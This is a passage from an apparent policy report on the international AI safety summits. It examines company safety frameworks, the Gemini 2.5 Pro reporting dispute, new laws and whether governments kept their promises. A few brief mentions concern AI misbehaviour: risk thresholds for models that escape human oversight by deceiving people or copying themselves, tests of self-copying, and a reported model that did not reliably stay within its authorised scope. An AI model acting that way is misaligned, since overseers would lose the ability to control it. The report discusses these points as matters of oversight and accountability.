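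The choice of languages also shows how membership affects evidence. The organisers wanted a mix of well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, but they needed fluent speakers among the institutes' staff. Kiswahili was the only African language they tested, and they did not test Hindi, Arabic or Spanish, each of which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the members' combined tests also included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. Those can run largely without people, but each new language needs translators and annotators.

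### A network for the Global South

On 20 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They were Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Other groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America joined them. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She said civil society organisations could fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI in clinics, courts and schools.

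Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives several examples of what standard tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that translates word for word could miss the emergency. Chenai Chair runs a hub for African languages at the research community Masakhane, which works on about 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 documented languages.

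The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support incident reporting
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on labour markets
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

These were plans, and it's unclear how much money the network has to carry them out. India's government supported the launch, and Microsoft promised infrastructure investment and data. Their support is useful to a new research group, but it could also be awkward for one that hopes to evaluate public welfare systems and commercial models.

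Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". Ravindran worried about duplication because similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. He suggested that the networks focus on problems that need cooperation across borders. Joining all four could use up the staff time that a small organisation meant to spend on research.

### Expertise and the money behind it

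One view is that technical panels should choose members for their expertise, regardless of where they come from. If a panel misjudges whether a model can help make a pathogen, governments may restrict useful research or miss a real threat, and better regional balance won't make up for the error. The EU's speaker at the General Assembly tied the UN Panel's legitimacy to its "scientific excellence and independence". Velasco and colleagues similarly suggest using a country's concentration of expert talent as one criterion for admitting it to a core group at the summits.

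That criterion is a problem because experts gather where their work is funded. Testing a frontier model takes computing power, access to the model and money for several well-paid staff. If seats go to countries that already have these resources, their experts also gain contacts and early information, which will favour them again in the next selection. Heidari, Dieng and Orji show the same effect on individual careers.

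There is weak evidence that funding helps. AI4D (2026), a programme that supports AI research in developing countries, reported that the Assembly had appointed experts from its network to the UN Panel, but funders try to pick researchers who would do well anyway. The report does fit the UN's experience that an open call could find strong candidates far beyond the usual institutions. With about 65 applicants for each seat, Guterres could probably get a regional mix without giving up much quality, though confirming this would require reading the applications.

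People who argue for choosing on expertise alone also assume that everyone means the same thing by expertise. Someone who can tell that a Kiswahili answer slips into dangerous advice has technical knowledge that a famous machine learning researcher may lack, and the joint test could not have worked without such people. Their knowledge would add much less to a study of whether a model can design a virus. It therefore makes sense to choose writers almost entirely for their knowledge of biology and AI when a chapter is about biological weapons, and to insist on a wide range of countries and languages when the work is about how systems behave in use.

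Adding seats for poorer countries will do little if nobody pays for the work needed to support them. The institutes could start by hiring the Global South network's partners to write and judge prompts in Hindi, Portuguese or Yoruba. Fluent annotators cost far less than a new institute, and the English prompts are already public.

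## What companies promised and whether they kept it

A government institute can test a closed AI model before its release only if the developer provides access to it. Sixteen developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to assess their models for severe risks and to tell the public how they were doing it. MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates their addition to 7 February 2025.

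That was three days before the Paris summit. The original sixteen companies had each promised to publish a safety framework by the summit, explaining how they would measure severe risks from their models and what they would do if a model became too dangerous.

### The promises, clause by clause

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. The first four commit a company to a sequence of steps. It assesses a model's risks before releasing it and compares the results with thresholds, which are levels of risk it has decided in advance are intolerable without safeguards. It explains which safeguards it will use. If the safeguards can't bring the risk below the threshold, the company doesn't develop or release the model.

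OpenAI's framework has a threshold for models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises to deploy such a model only after sufficiently reducing the risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The table below marks each promise against three of the four parts of accountability. It leaves out the fourth, a consequence for failure, because no clause includes one.

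| Promise | Specific standard? | Outside checker? | Duty to answer in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Clear date, loose contents | No | No |
| Assess risks, including before release (I) | Partly: the company chooses the tests | Optional | Only through clause VII |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | Partly: the company chooses the levels | Optional | Only through clause VII |
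| Explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds (III) | Partly | No | Only through clause VII |
| Don't develop or deploy a model that safeguards can't keep below the thresholds (IV) | Partly: the company judges the remaining risk | No | Only through clause VII |
| Keep improving these methods, and assign staff and resources (V, VI) | No | No | Only through clause VII |
| Tell the public how the company has carried out clauses I–VI (VII) | No date, broad exceptions | No | Yes, within those exceptions |
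| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) | Fairly clear, but no date | No | Yes |

Under Clause IV, which sounds the strictest, the company itself picks the threshold, runs the test, designs the safeguards and decides whether they have worked. Clause VIII is easier to check, since it is clear whether a company has explained who else took part. The clause covers civil society and the public as well as governments, but a company that consulted nobody could comply by saying so.

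Some clauses give governments a role, but only those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Companies should take input on their thresholds from these "home governments" as appropriate, and share with them details that are too sensitive to publish. The twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Canada and France, so no government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia has this role, even if many of its citizens use the models.

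The companies also said that, because the science is still developing, their approaches to the eight clauses "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish their reasons. Read literally, this would let a company drop its promise to stop and still comply by explaining why. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still keep them there.

In 2024 it was reasonable to be cautious about setting precise thresholds, because nobody could reliably measure most of these risks and a precise number might have been wrong. Still, the companies promised that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The difficulty of measuring risks also doesn't explain why the British and South Korean governments, which announced the commitments, named nobody to check even whether each company had published a document on time.

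### Who published a framework

Private groups did the checking instead. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline passed. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had publicly failed to fulfil the promise in full. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the tracker's results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

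The companies described as having "fully met" the promise received no grade higher than a B-, so the description is generous. A company could apparently fulfil each component of the promise but do so poorly. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR checks only whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Midas Project had named Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short. The two assessments differ partly because the Midas Project also grades the frameworks. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recorded xAI's framework as a draft.

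Eight signatories were missing from METR's December list, ten months after the deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). The others were Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI and IBM in the United States, Samsung in South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither company among the twelve.

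In July 2026 Mistral received a failing grade in an index from the Future of Life Institute, whose survey it had not answered. Mistral told Axios that such reports penalise companies whose models anyone can download (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that open models let outsiders check the work of a handful of powerful firms.

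This is a fair point about concentration of power, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish a framework. Meta has also released models for anyone to download, and it published a framework. Testing before release probably matters more for such models, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies.

The twelve published frameworks also differ in what they contain. By METR's count, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on all three lists, and Cohere appears on none. The Seoul text permits other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk, and clause IV can be read as requiring only one kind of halt, so a framework that lacks some of these elements may still comply. Even so, six of the twenty companies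 is a low number for the part of the promise that matters most in an emergency.

A company may also publish a framework without using it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) rated some frameworks as "substantially implemented" in its November 2025 index, but it based those ratings on the companies' own survey responses.

### Chinese companies outside the Seoul list

Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including promises to be open about models' capabilities and to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues,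 2026) reports that five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

Chinese law goes further than these promises in one respect, because it requires providers of many public AI services to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues observe that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that China also require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks.

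Outsiders therefore know less about Chinese models than they might expect from the number of signatures. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not disclose the evaluations. An African government considering a free Chinese model for its hospitals can't look up the results.

### Reading the frameworks closely

The most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each document on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute individual scores.

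Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, as nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied any company's best existing practice on each criterion.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Following the best practices would give a company a score of 75% in this area, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most mentioned no senior executive with specific responsibility for risk. Both practices are long established and familiar to large banks, so new science doesn't explain their absence.

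The finding most relevant to accountability is that companies worded their commitments vaguely. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

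Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". An observer who caught Google skipping a safeguard would therefore have to find out what all its rivals were doing before judging whether it had broken its promise. If several companies make their safeguards depend on each other's, they can all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

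The study's authors acknowledge its limits. They scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly and a careless one with a well-written document might score well. They also checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest. Its founder, who co-wrote the study, said that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies scored (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). The published reasoning makes any favouritism easier to spot.

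### The White House promises as a comparison

Before Seoul, the US government had collected its own set of voluntary promises. Seven companies signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their abilities and limitations.

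Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the documents that each of the sixteen companies had released by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator those documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and eleven scored zero.

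The studies of the White House and Seoul promises measured different things, so their results don't show that companies keep White House promises three times as well as Seoul ones. Wang and colleagues checked for public evidence that a company had done something it promised, such as offering rewards to people who find security flaws. SaferAI compared companies' plans with risk management standards that the companies had never promised to meet in full.

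The scores in the White House study are better read as a measure of how much an outsider can confirm, and a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Sensible security teams don't disclose all their security measures, and Wang and colleagues didn't count leaks or press reports. They also note that some promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models.

On that reading, both sets of promises were flawed because neither the White House nor, ten months later, the governments at Seoul created a way to monitor them. As a simple fix, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish an account of what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency but set no date for reporting, and the omission caused a dispute the following spring.

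### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company published no safety report with it. The rest of the story came out slowly:

- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. It would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, when the model went into full production. Google had by then opened the model to all its free users.
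- **9 April:** Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release. It contained only a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with test results, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.
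- **29 August:** An open letter accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The UK institute had received it only after the release.

PauseAI UK, a campaign group, published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) with the signatures of 60 British lawmakers, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to treat any model open to the public as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model, with the dates of their tests.

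Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Each accusation depends on a different part of the Seoul text. The most common was that Google published its safety results late. The companies had promised only to "publicly report" what their models can do, by no set date, and Google could argue that having to publish at launch would push its staff to rush the tests. But most people would expect a safety report by the time they can use the product, since its purpose is to inform them about the risks. Google could also have said when it signed that it wanted an extra month after launch.

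The second accusation is that Google broke clause I, in which companies promised to assess risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and a late report doesn't prove otherwise. Companies "should" consider outside tests "as appropriate", but that wording is too weak to establish a breach. Britain also isn't Google's home government under the commitments' definition, because the company has its headquarters in California. Giving the model to the British institute after release was a poor use of an institute that exists to find dangers early, but it probably didn't violate the text.

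The critics' best argument concerns Clause VIII. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says Google explicitly violated the clause by not saying, even when reporters asked, whether governments had taken part in testing. On a sensible reading, Google broke the clause in the spring and repaired most of the damage by answering in August. Google could claim that the August answer was compliance, since this clause has no deadline either. But if an answer after five months and a public letter counts as compliance, a company could hardly ever break the clause.

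At least one company did worse than Google. TIME noted that xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because its other systems did better on many tests. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI may have been right, but it alone decided whether its promise applied. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

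### Who may call it a breach

The Seoul text doesn't name anyone who can rule on such a dispute, so no third party had the authority to decide between PauseAI's accusations and Google's denial. The lawmakers' letter carried some prestige but didn't oblige Google to reply or produce documents. The British government had announced the commitments with South Korea, and its own institute knew when the model had arrived, but the public learned the order of events from Google's answer to a magazine.

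The two governments could have obtained a ruling without a court by asking a small panel to read the text and publish an opinion. Google could have defended its view of the missing date, and the panel could have proposed a date for next time. Other companies would then have known the rule before launching their own models. The panel might have found in Google's favour on two of the three accusations.

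Publicity had some effect. Google named its testers after months of questions, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) volunteered the names of Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode when it described testing of its models, including Gemini 3. The letter may have contributed, though Google could have had other reasons. Such pressure is more likely to work on a well-known company that cares about its reputation in London than on one that few journalists follow.

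### Promises to stop

The Gemini dispute was about documentation. Keeping Clause IV could cost a company much more, because the company may have to give up a product while its competitors carry on.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Seven months earlier, METR had counted these four among six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment.

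Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. This is good reason for caution about its letter grades, which ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's position matters less for the claim about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues had also found that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification.

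In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change drew particular attention because Anthropic had scored best in nearly every comparison.

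The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little. If its rivals continue, they will develop the same dangerous capabilities a few months later with fewer precautions, and the careful company will have lost its influence over them. But a pledge to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the company. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause.

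It's hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. Clause IV has no exception for competition, but the companies reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why. No one is responsible for deciding how far that right extends.

A company can also hold back a model voluntarily. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described how OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is evidence that companies don't always release whatever they can sell. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a less obvious problem would also have stopped the release.

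### New promises at New Delhi

Companies made further voluntary promises at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 about data on how people use AI and about evaluating models in more languages. These promises were closer to the host's priorities than to the severe risks companies had discussed at Seoul.

Both subjects matter to governments in the Global South. For example, a labour ministry could plan training better if it knew which tasks people were giving to chatbots. It often can't collect this information itself, but the companies already have much of it.

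Outsiders can check the promises only if companies add enough detail. A firm could name the languages it will test, publish the questions and commit to a date. The multilingual exercise that Singapore led could serve as a model. If a company reported results on the same prompts in the main languages of its ten largest markets, outsiders could verify them. If it announced only that it had "strengthened" its evaluations, they would have as little to verify as the people who tried to score the White House commitments.

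### From voluntary frameworks to law

Supporters of voluntary commitments have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that voluntary adoption showed lawmakers what safety frameworks looked like, so they could then require them. The frameworks started as an experiment. METR proposed the idea in 2023, the first company adopted one that September, and the Seoul summit spread the practice to companies on several continents.

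According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and those with the riskiest models must manage severe risks. A company can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, under which it gives the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under the timetable, the European Commission could start demanding information, access to models and recalls on 2 August 2026.

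California and New York have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require much the same from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report dangerous incidents. The deadline in New York is 72 hours, and the deadline in California is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

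These laws supply the parts of accountability that the Seoul promises lacked. An EU regulator can demand answers from companies and impose consequences. The EU's code also requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, which addresses the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticised. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

California's approach of fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives their lawyers a reason to make those frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have trouble deciding whether a company had broken a promise to "consider" a pause "as appropriate". The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

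It's also uncertain how much credit the Seoul summit deserves. The EU gave final approval to its AI Act in the same month as the summit, after years of negotiation, so the companies' promises can't have caused it. The promises more plausibly influenced the code that followed and the American state laws, which use the same structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards. Companies might have written frameworks without a summit, as a few already had, but a public deadline probably got more of them to do it sooner.

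Voluntary promises can also take the place of law. Peter Kyle, who later became Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, TIME reports, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align itself with the Trump administration. Britain, which started the summits, still had only voluntary promises from the companies when the lawmakers complained about Gemini that August.

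Most of the world's governments are in the same position. A recall ordered by the EU might protect people in Ghana if the company withdrew the model everywhere, and anyone can read a framework published under California's SB 53. But a Ghanaian regulator can't demand a test result from the EU's AI Office or bring a case under SB 53. Unless Ghana's parliament passes a law that foreign developers take seriously, Ghana depends on regulators who are accountable to voters in other countries.

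## What governments promised and who checks

Governments also made promises at the summits. These are harder to find than the companies' promises because officials mix them with sentences that contain no commitments.

One way to tell whether a sentence is a promise is to ask whether a government could fail to do what it describes. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers "recognize the transformative benefits of AI for the public sector". A minister could do nothing afterwards without breaking that statement. The ministers also "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets", the questions and tasks that testers give to a model. A country that never shared any would have let the others down, although it could cite the words "plan" and "as appropriate" as excuses.

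In New Delhi, governments made fewer promises that they could fail to keep. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published contains "we will" once, where the signatories promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. It contains "take note" six times and "voluntary" ten times.

### Four undertakings and their fate

| Undertaking | Who made it | Deadline | Result by October 2026 |
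|---|---|---|---|
| Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Before the Paris summit in February 2025 | No thresholds in the Paris or New Delhi texts |
| Collaborate on guidelines for safety testing | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | None | Ten-member network ran joint tests and issued its first joint guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026 |
| Advance further scientific reports on AI risk | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | First full report expected before Paris | Reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026 |
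| Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Paris signatories, February 2025 | None | General Assembly created both in August 2025 |

Ministers' most ambitious promise was to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They said a model might cross such a threshold by, for example, helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or escaping human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

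The ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* went further, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' paragraph doesn't contain the word "shared", so a government could argue that it never promised common thresholds.

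Outsiders urged the Paris summit to follow the plan. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* asked each participating country to commit formally to developing standard thresholds, and pointed out that nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines already have international ones. But in their statement, published on the Prime Minister of Canada's site, the Paris signatories don't mention thresholds and only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Officials may have worked on proposals in private, but no later summit text contains one. Meanwhile, companies have set their own thresholds.

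The work on testing went better. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network of AI safety institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco and has tested models jointly. But 27 countries and the EU made the promise at Seoul, and 14 of those countries belong to the network neither directly nor through the EU. The 14 include most of the Global South signatories, such as India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, for which other governments are doing the work.

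The scientific report appeared on time, but France, the next summit's host, made little use of it. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the French summit "sidelined" the scientists behind the report.

The Paris summit deserves only some of the credit for the UN bodies, since governments had already agreed to create them in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. A year after Paris, summit participants had apparently lost interest in them. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, calls it "particularly striking" that the New Delhi declaration, issued five months before the dialogue's first meeting, mentions neither body.

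The three promises that produced results each had an organisation with staff to carry them out: the institutes, the scientific report's secretariat and the UN. The 28 signatories shared responsibility for the thresholds, and no single organisation was in charge of them. That probably explains part of the difference, but thresholds were also the hardest of the four to agree on. A government that accepts a threshold is saying in advance when it would expect a company to stop, which could be expensive if the company is one of its own.

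### "Take note" and the four-part test

The signatories of the New Delhi declaration "take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", a framework for widening access to AI resources. The charter is one of the declaration's main results, so it is a fair example for the accountability test.

- **Specific standard:** No. A government takes note of the charter by signing the declaration, and nothing it does afterwards could break the promise. The signatories also call the charter "voluntary and non-binding".
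- **Outside checker:** No. Hickok and colleagues observe that the declaration set up no mechanism to track voluntary commitments.
- **Duty to answer in public:** No. Nobody may ask Brazil or Belgium what it did about the charter.
- **Consequence:** No. A government that ignores the charter stays on the list of endorsers.

The missing standard matters most, because without one an inspector would have nothing to measure compliance against. The signatories could have written, for example, "Each country with a public supercomputer will give 5% of its time to researchers from poorer countries by June 2027, and publish the hours they used," which an auditor could check quickly.

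Fewer governments would have signed a binding declaration. The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* describes the voluntary form as an attempt to reconcile the priorities of advanced AI economies with those of developing countries that want access to the technology. That is a good reason to avoid legal duties, but a weaker reason to avoid saying what signatories will do, since a voluntary promise can still include a numerical target and a deadline.

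### Why the summits have no review

Nobody is responsible for checking whether governments keep the promises they make at the summits. In July 2026, a year and a half after their first memo on the summit series, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

The next host may also want to change the theme, as France did in Paris. France had every right to do so, but a host that changes the theme gains little from devoting an hour of its leaders' time to promises made under the old one.

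The Paris summit was the obvious place for a review because the companies' safety frameworks and the ministers' proposals were both due by then. Yet RUSI reports that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies. Reviewing the governments would have been awkward too, because France would have had to question the US and UK about the Seoul text while both were refusing to sign the Paris one.

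Even a host willing to check progress would lack a baseline. Climate agreements usually measure emissions cuts from a stated year. The Seoul ministers committed to promoting AI education and "bridging AI and digital divides", but they didn't record how many people each country was training in May 2024 or how wide the divides were. A reviewer in 2027 could list new courses but couldn't tell whether governments had done more than they would have without the commitments.

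Some of this is easy to fix. Governments have announced hosts through 2028, so Switzerland and the next host could agree on one list of promises not yet met and pass it to later hosts.

### Partnership on AI's tracker

Partnership on AI, a private organisation, has volunteered to do part of the checking. In *Building Momentum*, published after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to state clearly what governments and others agreed at each summit, "and exactly where we stand on implementation".

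In July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue, Partnership on AI (2026) announced an online Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations document their work on responsible AI, and an annual report that will assess those records. The hub will "begin to track" actions that come out of international summits. The public won't have access until spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit in June, and neither announcement includes a verdict on any summit promise.

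Such a tracker has to attribute each promise to whoever made it. The organisation's own blog post praises the Delhi declaration for emphasising transparency and data on how people use AI, but the declaration mentions neither. Companies made the promise about usage data in a separate document, so a tracker would need to check whether the companies, rather than the ninety governments, have kept it.

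Partnership on AI has more than 150 partners, including some of the companies that made summit promises, and partners are helping to pay for the project. They can supply information that an outsider would struggle to get, but they also have an interest in how that information looks. The planned hub starts from what organisations report about themselves. It would be more useful for accountability if it also listed promises that nobody had reported on.

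### Scoring the G20

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has a method for checking governments that don't report to it. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, applied it to the G20 leaders' meeting that India hosted in September 2023, a separate event from the AI summit. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose some commitments from the leaders' declaration. They chose nine for this report, one of them on AI.
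2. They define the important words and write down what a member must do to earn each score.
3. Analysts look for what each member did after the summit, in this case until 19 May 2024.
4. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The analysts publish their evidence and reasons.
5. The researchers average the scores and invite corrections.

Leaders had promised to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance for AI". A member that did both got +1, and one that only promoted cooperation got 0. Eighteen of the twenty members scored +1, while Argentina and Mexico scored 0. The average was +0.90, or 95% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%.

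That result is excellent, but the standard was very low, and it would have been quite hard for a country to score −1. Renewing an old effort counted, and a verbal affirmation could count too. The analysts gave Argentina credit for agreeing to a General Assembly resolution on AI that the UN adopted by consensus, so every other G20 country could have claimed the same credit.

The scores still involve judgement. Argentina held a regional conference in October 2023 that covered guidelines for regulating AI in South America. That sounds like a discussion of international governance, and a more generous analyst might have given it +1. Argentina can argue for that score because the reasoning is public.

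Researchers could have used the method after Seoul, giving each signatory +1 for putting forward or backing a proposal on thresholds before Paris, 0 for only taking part in talks about one, and −1 for neither. They would have needed to write 28 short entries, without permission from any government. The scores would have shown which signatories had not acted on their plans, but not whether the summit caused any action, since a government might have acted for its own reasons.

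### Asking companies to fill in a form

The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, from its Hiroshima Process, has the reporting system that the summits lack. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code. The resulting system opened in February 2025 and covers companies and other developers rather than governments, but a summit host could ask governments for the same kind of report.

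Organisations answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name, asks for annual updates and periodically analyses the reports together. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate.

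Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. UDLAP, a Mexican university, puts the total at 24 by late 2025, but its page wrongly dates the G7's approval of the code to 2030, so its count may also be unreliable. The OECD introduced a second version of the form in June and asked for reports by 1 September to include in its next analysis (OECD, 2026).

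If the figure of 24 is right, only about five more organisations joined in the rest of 2025. Outsiders can compare and quote the companies' reports. But the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and companies that don't report face no penalty, so outsiders learn most about the companies that are already fairly open.

### Governments questioning each other

Bąk and colleagues suggest the UN's Universal Periodic Review as inspiration for the Global Dialogue. In that review, the Human Rights Council examines each UN member state's human rights record about every five years.

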